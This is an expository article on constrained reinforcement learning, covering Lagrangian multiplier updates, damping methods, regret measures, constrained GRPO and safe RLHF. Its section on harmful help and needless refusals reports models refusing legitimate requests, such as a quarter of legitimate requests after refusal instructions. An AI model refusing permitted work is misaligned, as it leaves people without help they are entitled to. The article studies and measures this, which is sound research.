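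Training usually changes the policy gradually, so harm swings slowly instead of jumping. Suppose that after each change in λ, the share of group B that the hospital treats moves by 0.01 × (24 − 6λ), where 24 − 6λ is the penalised score of treating all of B. If the hospital starts by treating half of B at λ = 3, with a multiplier step of 0.1, harm swings between about 5.1 and 8.9, and each full cycle takes about 33 updates. The swings never shrink, because λ keeps rising while harm is above 7. By the time harm falls back to 7, λ is well above 4, so harm keeps falling.

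### Which policy to keep

Developers normally save the policy from the last update. For the hospital, that policy harms either 10 patients or 4, depending on when training stops. Retraining from scratch at the final λ has the same two possible results. Averaging the multipliers gives 4.05, at which the hospital treats only A. The best saved policy that meets the budget also treats only A, which gives up 12 units of benefit.

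The guarantees for these algorithms usually apply to a policy drawn at random from all those produced during training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, 2026) object that this requires storing every policy and may pick one that violates the constraint badly. Practitioners therefore deploy the last policy, to which the guarantee doesn't apply. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid having to choose a policy by keeping the multiplier in the agent's state, but the alternation remains.

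### Errors that cancel

The same problem affects measures of harm during learning. Regret is the sum, over episodes, of how far each policy falls short of the best capped benefit, and violation is the sum of how far each policy's expected harm exceeds the budget. The "weak" versions of these sums let negative terms cancel positive ones, while the "strong" versions count only the positive terms. Over 100 rounds of the hospital's alternation, both weak sums are zero, but the strong violation is 50 × 3 = 150 and the strong regret is 50 × 12 = 600. Both strong sums grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

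Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, argue for the strong versions with the example of a self-driving car, which can't make up for past crashes by being overly safe in other episodes. The cancellation also occurred in the simulations in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, where strong regret could grow linearly under the standard algorithms but did not under regularised ones. The linear growth happens only when the objective conflicts with the constraint, since otherwise the constraint is easy to satisfy.

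*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces the open problem to work by Efroni and colleagues in 2020. Their algorithms with low strong regret relied on linear programs, and their multiplier methods allowed cancellation. The regularised method in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* later reduced the strong sums to about T^0.93 over T episodes, and Stradi and colleagues reduced them further to about √T. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, this lowers the sums from about 380,000 to 1,000.

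The multiplier in the better method jumps between two values. It is zero when an optimistic estimate of harm is within the budget, and (L + 1)/ρ otherwise, where L is the number of steps in an episode and ρ is the largest margin by which any policy can meet the constraints. With 10 steps and a margin of 0.5, it is either 0 or 22. The policy learner can handle these jumps because it comes from research on rewards that an adversary may change in every episode. A jumping multiplier is therefore not a problem as long as the policy responds to it gradually. However, the algorithm takes ρ as an input, and the upper value is infinite for a budget of zero because ρ is then zero.

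Low strong violation doesn't guarantee that the last policy is good, because a few poor policies late in training may add little to the sum. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives a guarantee for the returned policy, but this guarantee doesn't limit the harm done during training.

### Damping the swings

Control engineers know the standard update as integral control, because λ is a running total of past excesses. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, added two other terms from the PID controller, a standard device for keeping temperatures or speeds at a set value:

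λ = max(0, K_I × sum of past excesses + K_P × current excess + K_D × change in excess)

The proportional term, with gain K_P, responds to harm immediately, and the derivative term, with gain K_D, responds when harm starts to rise. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results on Safety Gym at the time.

The proportional term alone stops the slow swings in the hospital example. If the weight in each policy update is λ plus half the current excess, harm is within 0.1 of the budget after 33 updates and stays there.

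Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, explain why this works. The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969, adds a squared charge to the penalised objective:

J_Y − λ(J_H − δ) − (c/2)(J_H − δ)²

A small change in the policy affects this objective as if the penalty weight were λ + c(J_H − δ), which is the weight a proportional-integral controller with K_P = c would use. If harm is far below the budget, the method stops penalising it.

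For constraints that must hold exactly, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that the two methods produce the same sequence of policies from matching starting points. For budgets, the sequences can differ because the methods apply the floor at zero in different places. But both methods are stable at the same solutions as long as every binding budget has a positive multiplier.

The equivalence requires a single gradient step on the policy between changes in λ. If the hospital instead finds the best policy for each weight, it still treats either A alone or both A and B under PI control, unless λ is exactly 4. The explicit augmented Lagrangian works even in this case because its squared charge breaks the tie at λ = 4. With c = 0.1 and λ = 3.9, the best policy treats A and two thirds of B, for a harm of 8. The update then gives λ = 3.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 4, where the best policy treats A and half of B.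 Its harm is exactly 7, so λ stays at 4.

When the agent can't randomise, the squared charge also lets a damped multiplier find solutions that no fixed penalty weight can. In the earlier dose example, with benefit 1 − cos x, harm sin x and a budget of 0.6, no weight selects the right dose because the score curves upwards there. With the weight set to the matching slope of 0.75, the score's second derivative at that dose is 1.25. The squared charge subtracts 0.64c from this, so the dose becomes a local maximum when c is above about 2.

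A larger c damps the swings more but slows training, because it makes the problem ill-conditioned, meaning some directions need much smaller steps than others. Nobody can calculate the right c without knowing the solution. *CSPO* adds that the usual method uses c as the multiplier's step size too, which can make λ grow too fast and oscillate. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien let the designer choose a separate, smaller step size for the multiplier.

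*PPO-EAL* (2026) uses a simpler version for robots, with a squared penalty only on harm above the budget. In the hospital example, this breaks the tie only among policies that exceed the budget. At λ = 4, every policy on the trade-off curve with a harm between 4 and 7 still has the same score, and raising λ to 4.1 lowers the harm to 4.

### Guarantees for the last policy

Another way to make the last policy converge is to regularise both the policy and the multiplier. A KL or entropy term makes the best policy change smoothly with λ. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) also analyses a multiplier that shrinks slightly at each update:

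new λ = max(0, (1 − ημ)λ + η(J_H − δ))

Here μ is a small positive number. If λ settles at a positive value, the amount subtracted at each update, ημλ, must equal the amount added, η(J_H − δ). So J_H = δ + μλ, and the policy exceeds the budget by μλ. With a KL strength of 2 and a μ of 0.1, the hospital's harm settles at about 7.4.

If μ is zero, the same KL strength and a step size of 0.1 bring λ to 4.05 and harm to 7. But a KL strength of 0.2 is too weak for that step size, and λ oscillates between about 3.9 and 4.2. So weaker regularisation brings the solution closer to that of the original problem but requires smaller steps.

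Lu and colleagues instead use the augmented Lagrangian, which doesn't need to change the solution. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that after about 1/ε² changes in the multiplier, the last policy's benefit is within ε of the best and the policy violates the constraint by at most ε. Each change requires many policy updates, and the total number of gradient evaluations grows like 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes 64 times as many. They give a rate of 1/ε¹⁰ for an earlier regularised method, for which halving the error takes 1,024 times as many, though some methods that work only for small problems are much faster. They also assume that the process can start in any state.

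They extend the result to policies that use a limited set of features, if those features can represent each update almost exactly. (The printed condition allows a bias of order 1/ε¹⁶, which would be enormous. The exponent must have the wrong sign.)

In tests on a small grid with a cliff, the standard method oscillated, while the augmented Lagrangian and two regularised methods converged smoothly. With limited features, the augmented Lagrangian still found the best policy, but so did PPO-Lagrangian, which has no guarantee. PPO-Lagrangian combines the standard multiplier update with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. On simulated robots, the augmented Lagrangian performed about as well as established algorithms. It now has a proof and also runs on large problems, but there is little evidence that it gives better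 policies there.

### Disturbance rejection and structured responses

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the multiplier λ using active disturbance rejection control, a technique from engineering. The method treats noise and changes in the policy as a single disturbance, estimates it from measured harm, and adjusts λ to cancel it. The budget also starts at the current level of harm and tightens smoothly to δ, so that λ doesn't rise sharply if the policy is unsafe at first.

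The final formula for λ is a PID controller that follows the moving budget, plus a correction for the budget's acceleration. The new parts are therefore the gradual tightening of the budget and a rule for setting the gains. In one test, removing the gradual tightening raised the share of training spent in violation from 33 to 65 percent, and removing the rule for a key gain raised it to 54 percent.

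The table gives this share for two simulated driving robots. PPO and TRPO learn from data gathered under the current policy, while TD3 reuses older data.

| Algorithm and task | Standard multiplier | PID | Disturbance rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

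The improvement is consistent but uneven, and the PPO results on RacecarGoal vary by 19 to 25 points either way. The gains still need tuning. Raising one gain from 0.01 to 1 increased the share from 20 to 70 percent, which was still below the 79 percent for PID.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from the fact that, for a fixed policy, the λ that minimises λ(δ − J_H) jumps from zero to its maximum as harm crosses the budget. They replace this with a smooth response that depends on the costs of individual runs and gives more weight to runs with a high penalised reward. If every run has the same harm, it reduces to

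λ = b(2J_H − δ)

whenever this is positive and below the maximum, where b is a setting. The penalty therefore starts at half the budget, before any violation.

But the formula also makes λ depend on harm, so training can settle away from the budget. If every cohort had the same harm, the hospital with b = 1 would settle at a harm of 5.5, where λ = 2 × 5.5 − 7 = 4. With b = 0.1, λ could never exceed 1.7, so the hospital would treat everyone and harm 12 patients. It would settle at the budget of 7 only with b = 4/7. Yu and colleagues prove that the right value of b gives the optimal policy, but that value depends on λ*.

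The main experiments used b = 0.1, and average harm stayed within budget. On a simulated four-legged robot, the share of training updates that exceeded the budget fell from 38.7 percent with PPO-Lagrangian to 6.7 percent, with almost the same final reward. The multiplier λ changed more than ten times as much per update as it did with PPO-Lagrangian, so small changes in λ are not a sign of good control.

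On HASARD, a set of video-game tasks that an agent plays from images, the new method was the only one to meet the average budget in all 18 settings. PID exceeded it in nine, but never by more than 5 percent. On one task with a budget of 50, the new method used only 12.8 and earned more than twice PID's reward. PID used almost the whole budget, so its lower reward must come from how well the policy learned rather than from a tighter limit.

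### Constrained GRPO

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which avoids the second network that PPO needs to predict future reward. For each prompt, the model generates a group of answers, and GRPO scores each answer relative to the others:

A_i = (R_i − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

Training then makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and the rest less likely.

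Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, add adaptive multipliers to Group Relative Policy Optimization. Each cost C_k is 1 if an answer breaks rule k and 0 otherwise, so a budget of 0.01 allows up to 1 percent of answers to break that rule. The multipliers λ_k and the weight on the reward, λ_R, add up to 1.

The obvious way to include the costs is to combine everything first, as S = λ_R R − Σ λ_k C_k, and then normalise S within the group. Let Z_R and Z_k be the reward and costs after normalising each one separately, and let σ_R, σ_k and σ_S be the standard deviations of the reward, cost k and S. Then

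A = (λ_R σ_R / σ_S) Z_R − Σ (λ_k σ_k / σ_S) Z_k

The effective weight of cost k is therefore λ_k σ_k / σ_S instead of λ_k. Because σ_S depends on all the multipliers and on how the reward and costs vary together, changing one multiplier changes every effective weight.

For example, suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 3, a single cost has a standard deviation of 4, the two are uncorrelated, and both weights are 1. (The weights don't add up to 1 here, to keep the numbers simple.) Then σ_S is 5, and the effective weights are 0.6 for the reward and 0.8 for the cost. Doubling the multiplier raises σ_S to 8.5. The cost's effective weight rises by only 17 percent, to 0.94, while the reward's falls by 41 percent, to 0.35.

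In the extreme case, every answer in a group earns the same reward, so all the variation in S comes from the costs. With a single cost, σ_S equals λσ_C, so λ cancels and the effective weight is 1 even if λ is tiny.

The proposed fix is to normalise the reward and each cost separately and combine them afterwards:

A = λ_R Z_R − Σ λ_k Z_k

The effective weights are now the multipliers. Girgis and colleagues caution that this doesn't exactly preserve the original penalised objective. In the original units, the penalty for one violation is now λ_k σ_R / (λ_R σ_k) units of reward. σ_k is 0.5 if the model breaks a rule in half of its answers and about 0.1 if it does so in 1 percent, so at the same multipliers the penalty per violation is about five times as high when violations are that rare.

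Combining first keeps the weight of a violation relative to reward at λ_k / λ_R for every prompt. In the example, doubling the multiplier doubled the ratio of the two effective weights, as it should. Only the size of the whole update varies between prompts. With the fix, the relative weight of a violation can itself vary between prompts. The adaptive multiplier could make up for this if the standard deviations were the same for every prompt. Because they aren't, a policy can meet the budget and still bring less benefit than possible, as can happen when a hospital weights harm differently in different groups. The case for the fix therefore rests mainly on experiments.

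In the first, an agent had to cross a ten-by-ten grid without running its battery low or stepping on lava, which covered a fifth of the squares. Both kinds of violation had a limit of 1 percent. When the algorithm combined the reward and penalties before normalising, both violation rates quickly fell to nearly zero and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. With separate normalisation, the rates rose towards their limits, so the agent used its harm budget. In a separate test with fixed weights, combining first made the agent avoid almost all lava at a weight of just 0.01. The cancellation of λ predicts this for groups in which every run reaches the goal.

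In the second experiment, a model with three billion parameters learned to plan driving routes. The constraints required it to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction in 99 percent of cases. The table shows results on difficult test scenes. The overall score combines safety with progress and comfort, and the altered scenes test whether the model can recover from mistakes.

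| Method | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Overall score | Overall score, altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, best fixed weights tested | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised separately | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
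| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

The fix improved all of Constrained GRPO's results, but PPO-Lagrangian had fewer collisions and did better on the altered scenes. No method kept the car on the drivable area in as many as 99 percent of the test scenes. The experiment tried only two sets of fixed weights, so it is weak evidence that no fixed weight could do as well as an adaptive one.

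The third experiment used school mathematics problems, with short answers as the objective and constraints on correctness and format. At seven billion parameters, the model that combined first averaged 120 tokens (words or word fragments) per answer but got 73.1 percent right. Separate normalisation raised this to 88.7 percent with 257 tokens, and PPO-Lagrangian reached 89.1 percent with 328. In the two smaller models, separate normalisation gave the highest share of correct answers, at 71.2 and 80.2 percent.

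In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) adapt GRPO to a hybrid vehicle whose battery must end a 3,605-step trip close to a target charge. They subtract the penalty from the reward before normalising, which Girgis and colleagues advise against, but they normalise each time step separately and then add a bonus for runs that meet the target and a penalty for those that miss it. Because this bonus and penalty come after normalisation, σ_S can't dilute them. On average, 75.4 percent of runs met the target, compared with 27.4 percent for PPO-Lagrangian, and the return was within 3.7 percent of the optimum. The multiplier rises whenever any run in a batch misses the target and falls only when none does, so it pushes towards zero violations even though the stated problem allows some.

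## How the choice of formulation changes benefit and harm

A weight of 3 and a harm budget of 10 both lead the hospital to treat groups A and B, for a benefit of 64. Suppose the treatment then becomes more dangerous for group B, so that treating the whole group harms 12 patients on average instead of 6. Or suppose the treatment works better than before and every benefit figure doubles. In both cases the weight and the budget now lead to different policies:

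| Change | Response | Expected harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's harm doubles | Retrain with a weight of 3 | 4 | 40 |
| B's harm doubles | Retrain with a budget of 10 | 10 | 52 |
| B's harm doubles | Keep the old policy | 16 | 64 |
| All benefits double | Retrain with a weight of 3 | 12 | 136 |
| All benefits double | Retrain with a budget of 10 | 10 | 128 |
| All benefits double | Keep the old policy | 10 | 128 |

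When B's harm doubles, treating B scores 24 − 3 × 12 = −12 at the old weight, so the hospital stops treating it. Under the budget of 10 units of harm, group A uses 4, and the remaining 6 are enough to treat half of B. (Group C now brings as much benefit per unit of harm as B, so treating C and a third of B gives the same totals.) The hospital makes either adjustment only if somebody measures the new harm and retrains the policy. If it keeps following the old policy, it harms 16 patients on average, even though that policy once met the budget.

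The retrained capped policy harms one patient for every 2 units of benefit in group B, although the hospital used to turn away group C, which had the same ratio. If avoiding one harm is worth 3 units of benefit, treating only group A is worth 40 − 12 = 28, the capped policy 52 − 30 = 22, and the old policy 64 − 48 = 16. The budget was meant as a ceiling, but the optimal capped policy uses all of it whenever allowing more harm would bring any more benefit.

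When the benefits double, treating group C yields 8 units of benefit and harms 2 patients, so a hospital with a penalty weight of 3 treats C as well. That is reasonable if patients gain twice as much, but not if only the units of benefit have changed.

### Prices and quantities

Economists have studied the same choice in pollution control. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) considers a planner who must set either a tax or a fixed limit before knowing exactly what cleanup will cost. With complete knowledge, the choice makes no difference as long as costs and benefits have the usual convex shape, which is the same condition as the concave trade-off curve. With incomplete knowledge, as *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) later summarised, a fixed price leaves the quantity uncertain, while a fixed quantity leaves the cost of the last unit uncertain.

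Weitzman derived a formula for small errors, which carries over to weights and budgets. Let a be the rate at which the slope of the trade-off curve falls as harm rises, b the rate at which the damage from one more unit of harm rises, and σ² the variance of unforeseen shifts in the slope. If the designer has chosen the best weight and the best budget for average conditions, the expected advantage of the weight is

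σ²(a − b) / (2a²)

Suppose that at a harm of H, one more unit of harm adds 10 − H units of benefit on average, but the actual amount is equally likely to be 2 higher or 2 lower. At a harm of 6, one more unit does 4 units of damage, which equals the average added benefit, so the best weight is 4 and the best budget is 6. With that weight, harm ends up at 8 if the added benefit is higher than average and at 4 if it is lower. The budget keeps harm at 6 in both cases.

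If every unit of harm does the same damage, b is zero and the weight produces the ideal amount of harm in both cases. The budget loses 2 units of value in each case, because it forbids worthwhile treatment in one and permits wasteful treatment in the other. But if each unit of harm does 3 more units of damage than the one before, the ideal amount of harm moves only to 6.5 or 5.5. The weight then loses 4.5 units of value in each case, and the budget loses only 0.5.

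Harm to separate patients is probably close to the first case, since the tenth person harmed suffers as much as the first. A hospital with ten intensive-care beds fits the second case, because an eleventh patient with severe side effects can't get a bed. Weitzman's own example is the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming.

Weitzman also warned that prices are unreliable when the curvature a is close to zero, because a small miscalculation then changes the quantity a lot. The hospital's trade-off curve has straight pieces, where a is exactly zero, so a tiny error around a weight of 4 moves harm from 4 to 10. Weitzman suspected that planners who don't know the curvatures well would often prefer quantities, which are better for avoiding very bad mistakes.

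A penalty weight compares more favorably with fixed budgets when many separate units share it. Suppose n equal hospitals together have the trade-off curve above, their slopes shift independently, and damage depends steeply on total harm. The weight's advantage over a separate fixed budget for each hospital is 2 − 6/n. With one hospital, the budget is better by 4. With four or more, the weight is better because its errors partly cancel in the total while each hospital still adapts to its own conditions.

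A designer can also use both a penalty weight and a harm budget. Weitzman points out that the combination can't do worse than either alone, since each is a special case of it. If the hospital maximises J_Y − 3J_H subject to a harm budget of 10, it treats only A when B's harm doubles, and harm stays at 10 when all benefits double.

Solving a problem with a harm budget yields a multiplier that can later serve as a penalty weight, but the multiplier may be inaccurate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulated producer that chooses between dirty and clean energy under a carbon budget. The exact multiplier is 1.20, but the learned one settled at about 1.40. A regulator who used the learned multiplier as a carbon price would charge 17 percent too much. The algorithm also found only a deterministic approximation to the exact policy, which randomises in one state.

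### Measured trade-off curves

Nobody can calculate the trade-off curve for a simulated robot, so researchers estimate it from trained policies. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimated it for eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In four tasks a robot navigates among hazards, and in the other four it runs under a speed limit. They trained policies with PPO at 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, ten times each from different random starts, and recorded average return and cost at the end of training. They then trained policies under two cost limits per task, using the standard multiplier update, a PID update, and a fixed weight chosen for each limit from the results of the first experiment. The two experiments took 2,480 runs in total.

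The curves show that the same cost limit can be strict in one task and loose in another, and that changing the limit can affect return more at some values than at others within a task. In the Circle task, return falls steeply when the limit drops below about 20, but raising it beyond 20 gains little. In the Button task, the slope is roughly constant. The curve for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is steep up to a cost of about 25, nearly flat from there to 300, and then steep again.

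The Hopper curve flattens and then steepens, which the true trade-off curve can't do because mixing policies makes it concave. Spoor and colleagues attribute some irregularities to smoothing across very different runs, but training that stopped short of the optimum could also produce them. Their preliminary tests with another algorithm gave curves with different shapes, even though the true curve depends only on the task.

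They also conclude that the speed-limit tasks are more restrictive, because their slopes are generally steeper. But they attribute the steeper slopes to the larger scale of return and cost in those tasks. A slope is measured in return per unit of cost, so slopes can be compared within one task, but they don't show which of two tasks with different units is stricter.

The table gives average return and cost for four of the tasks:

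| Task and cost limit | Fixed weight: return, cost | Standard multiplier: return, cost | PID: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 10 | 43.4, 3.9 | 42.4, 9.6 | 41.3, 4.1 |
| Circle, 25 | 45.2, 4.8 | 41.8, 19.9 | 46.1, 23.4 |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8, 8.5 | 6.6, 9.1 | 22.3, 27.5 |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8, 25.5 | 22.8, 25.5 | 24.7, 30.8 |
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292, 6.3 | 1,683, 24.5 | 1,444, 26.6 |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980, 429 | 1,683, 358 | 1,713, 347 |
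| Ant, 25 | −2,602, 0.5 | 3,387, 27.8 | 3,332, 18.6 |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023, 506 | 2,727, 323 | 2,204, 377 |

With the standard multiplier, raising the limit from 10 to 25 more than triples the return in the Goal task but does not increase it in Circle. In Hopper, raising the limit sixteenfold does not change the return.

The fixed weights gave costs far from their targets, even though Spoor and colleagues had chosen them from a sweep of the same task. In Circle, the weight for a limit of 25 gave a cost of 4.8, and in Ant, the weight for a limit of 400 gave 506. Across all sixteen combinations of task and limit, the fixed weight and PID each kept average cost within the limit nine times. The standard multiplier did so twelve times and never exceeded the limit by more than 11 percent. Among the methods that met the limit, the fixed weight had the highest return in only two combinations.

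Spoor and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere. That is true of returns, but in their results the standard update was best at meeting the limit on average. PID did worse than in the studies that introduced it, but Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of its gains, with the derivative term switched off. Costs also varied widely between runs. With the fixed weight for a limit of 400, Hopper's cost had a standard deviation of 199, so many single runs must have been far over the limit. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need. They also recommend testing every method at several limits, such as 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper, since a single limit may fall where the curve is flat and the choice of method hardly matters.

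### New patients and new tasks

All of these tests took place under the training conditions. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to manage simulated diabetes and then tested them on patients who weren't in the training data. Across eight algorithms, policies that had met their constraints in training often violated the safety requirements on the new patients. Like the hospital that keeps treating A and B, these policies could not respond when the harm changed. A filter that blocks actions when a learned model predicts danger increased the time patients spent in the healthy glucose range by 13 to 14 percent for the stronger algorithms.

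Another remedy is to keep updating the multiplier after training, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues did. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that learns a new task from its history of attempts, without any change to its parameters. A second output predicts the immediate cost of each action, and the agent reweights its actions by exp(−λ × predicted cost). The multiplier λ starts at zero and follows the standard update after each episode.

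The baseline was a fixed λ on the same network, chosen on training tasks as the value with the fewest violations among those that didn't clearly reduce the return. The test tasks had unfamiliar layouts or speed limits, and each trial had its own randomly drawn budget.

| Environment | Final return: fixed, adaptive | Mean cost: fixed, adaptive | Episodes over budget: fixed, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
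| DarkRoom (grid) | 0.831, 0.832 | 3.47, 3.45 | 19.0%, 18.0% |
| PointGoal (navigation) | 0.150, 0.164 | 10.17, 9.69 | 13.7%, 13.7% |
| CarGoal (navigation) | 0.484, 0.461 | 13.29, 11.80 | 18.7%, 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah (speed limit) | 220.8, 218.5 | 3.94, 3.59 | 18.0%, 15.8% |
| Ant (speed limit) | 274.4, 286.4 | 3.49, 4.08 | 17.4%, 18.4% |

The adaptive multiplier lowered mean cost in four environments and raised both cost and return in Ant. The differences are small and may not come from the feedback. The adaptive multiplier rose well above the fixed value on training tasks in three environments, so a larger fixed weight might have done as well. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a fixed weight equal to the adaptive multiplier's average.

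Neither version comes close to keeping every episode within budget. The multiplier is zero in the first episode, so it has no effect until the agent has done some harm, and it acts only on the cost of the next step. In Ant, 18.4 percent of episodes went over budget with the multiplier, compared with 21.0 percent without it, but the average excess per episode rose from 1.56 to 2.23 because the remaining violations were larger.

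### Harmful help and needless refusals

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) made a cap on harm a standard approach for language models with *Safe RLHF*. They asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately and trained a network to score each. They first wrote the requirement as a limit on every response, but switched to a limit on average harm because the stricter version is hard to train for. In their tests, an adaptive multiplier balanced the two scores better than a fixed weight. Chittepu and colleagues describe later methods that replace the cap on the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of harm scores.

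Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to both the multiplier and the harm score. Safe RLHF trains the harm score mostly on comparisons between pairs of responses. Five responses give ten comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels, so a harmless response can get an unsafe score because another was even safer. The score also reacts to words. For example, it gave an unsafe rating to a reply that advised calling a locksmith.

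Pandit and colleagues train a classifier on plain safe-or-unsafe labels instead, and replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty weight on average harm above the threshold. Their theorem states that the excess is at most ε if the weight is at least R/ε, where rewards lie between −R and R, but the condition should be 2R/ε because two average rewards can differ by 2R. Both values are very large when ε is small, and in practice they use a moderate weight that the theorem doesn't cover. People preferred their model's answers to the baseline's in about 60 percent of comparisons, but they changed both the harm score and the penalty, so this result doesn't show which change helped.

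The accuracy of the score matters even more when a designer states the budget as a rate. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a small model that answers questions about images, with budgets of 10 percent each for harmful help and for refusing legitimate requests. The second budget is necessary because a model could satisfy the first by refusing everything. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests cut harmful answers from 17.1 to 5.0 percent, but the model then refused a quarter of legitimate requests.

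During training, a separate model estimates the probability that each response is harmful and the probability that it is a refusal. Each multiplier rises while the corresponding average estimate is above its budget. Suppose an average estimate is too high by b. If the multiplier settles between zero and its maximum, the estimate equals the budget ε, so the true rate is ε − b. If no policy can reach that rate, the multiplier rises to its maximum. If the true rate is already below ε − b, the multiplier falls to zero and the budget has no effect.

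One of Han's scorers gave a refusal rate of 18 percent when the true rate was 2 percent. With that 16-point error, meeting a 10 percent budget would have required a true rate of −6 percent, which is impossible. The refusal multiplier therefore kept climbing and pushed the model away from refusing anything, including harmful requests. Han corrected the estimates with an increasing function fitted to a few hundred labelled responses, and used an advantage formula that keeps the multiplier from cancelling, as in Constrained GRPO. On about a thousand new adversarial prompts, the average rate of harmful answers was 8.9 percent with ordinary training, 7.6 percent with uncorrected budgets and 4.8 percent with corrected ones.

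Han then deliberately distorted a more accurate scorer's estimates by raising each probability to the power 0.3 or cubing it. Raising 0.2 to the power 0.3 gives 0.62, and cubing it gives 0.008, but neither changes which response ranks as more harmful.

| Estimates used for penalties and budgets | Harm multiplier | Refusal multiplier | Harmful answers, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated (power 0.3) | 10, the maximum | 10, the maximum | 7.1% |
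| As reported by the scorer | 1.4 | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| Corrected | 1.8 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Deflated (cubed) | 0 | 0 | 12.2% |

The multipliers are from the first run, and every row showed the same pattern in the other two. With deflated estimates, the model was no safer than without a budget, even though both budgets appeared to be met during training.

If a measurement error adds the same amount to every policy's harm, a fixed weight still selects the same policy because all penalised scores fall equally, but a budget becomes stricter by that amount. For example, if the hospital's records wrongly count 3 extra harms whatever it does, it still treats A and B under a weight of 3, but a budget of 10 allows only 7 real harms. If the records instead double every harm, both formulations become too strict. The weight of 3 acts like 6, so the hospital treats only A, and the budget of 10 acts like 5.

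The error in Han's refusal estimates was nearly constant, at 14 to 18 points throughout training. In a single set of runs with that scorer, the rate of harmful answers was 12.7 percent with uncorrected budgets, 9.7 percent with a fixed weight of 2 on harm and no penalty for refusals, and 7.1 percent with corrected budgets. So a poorly measured budget can be worse than a rough weight. Dropping only the refusal budget lowered the rate from 12.7 to 9.0 percent, which suggests that most of the extra harmful answers came from that budget.

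Han also tested whether a fixed weight, chosen after training with the budget, could replace the budget. With the more accurate scorer, the harm multiplier peaked at 2.0 and settled at 1.4, and harmful answers fell from 12.2 to 7.6 percent. Training again with the weight fixed at 2 gave 8.1 percent, a statistically indistinguishable result. Fixing it at 1.42 gave 12.0 percent, hardly better than no penalty. Han infers that a weight that works can be identified only from the whole path of the multiplier. The evidence for this is weak, because each weight was run only once and the budget itself lowered harm by only 0.2 points in one of three runs. The runs also lasted only 80 steps, so a high early penalty could affect the result in a way it wouldn't at an exact optimum.

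Setting a harm budget also didn't guarantee that the policy met it. With a budget of 5 percent, the training estimate of harm was still 9 percent when training ended, and the multiplier was still rising.

### Requirements and preferences

Ramirez and colleagues used their cosine example to show that a fixed weight may be unable to select the capped solution. They also give two arguments for constraints that apply even when a matching weight exists. Both concern non-negotiable requirements, such as a memory limit for a model that has to run on a phone.

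Finding a suitable penalty weight can take several training runs. In one reported example, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero. A search that repeatedly halved the range of possible weights needed seven full training runs to come within one percentage point of that target, whereas earlier work had solved the same problem in a single run with a multiplier.

In another test, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent. The test used 20 fixed weights, each about 2.15 times the one before, and the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier. None of the weights brought the average within a percentage point of 70 percent, but 15 of the step sizes did. A weight of 1 gave an average of 54 percent, and the next weight gave at least 75 percent. The multiplier reached 84 percent accuracy at the target, while the closest fixed weight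 that met the requirement reached 74 percent.

Ramirez and colleagues concede that a weight between 1 and 2.15 might well hit the target, so the test measures how hard the weight is to find, which determines how much tuning a developer must do. A wide range of step sizes can work because the step size affects how well training solves the problem, whereas the weight determines which problem it solves. The multiplier made each run only 2 to 5 percent longer. But these were ordinary learning problems with little randomness between runs. In the robot tasks of Spoor and colleagues, even an adaptive multiplier missed its limit in a quarter of the cases.

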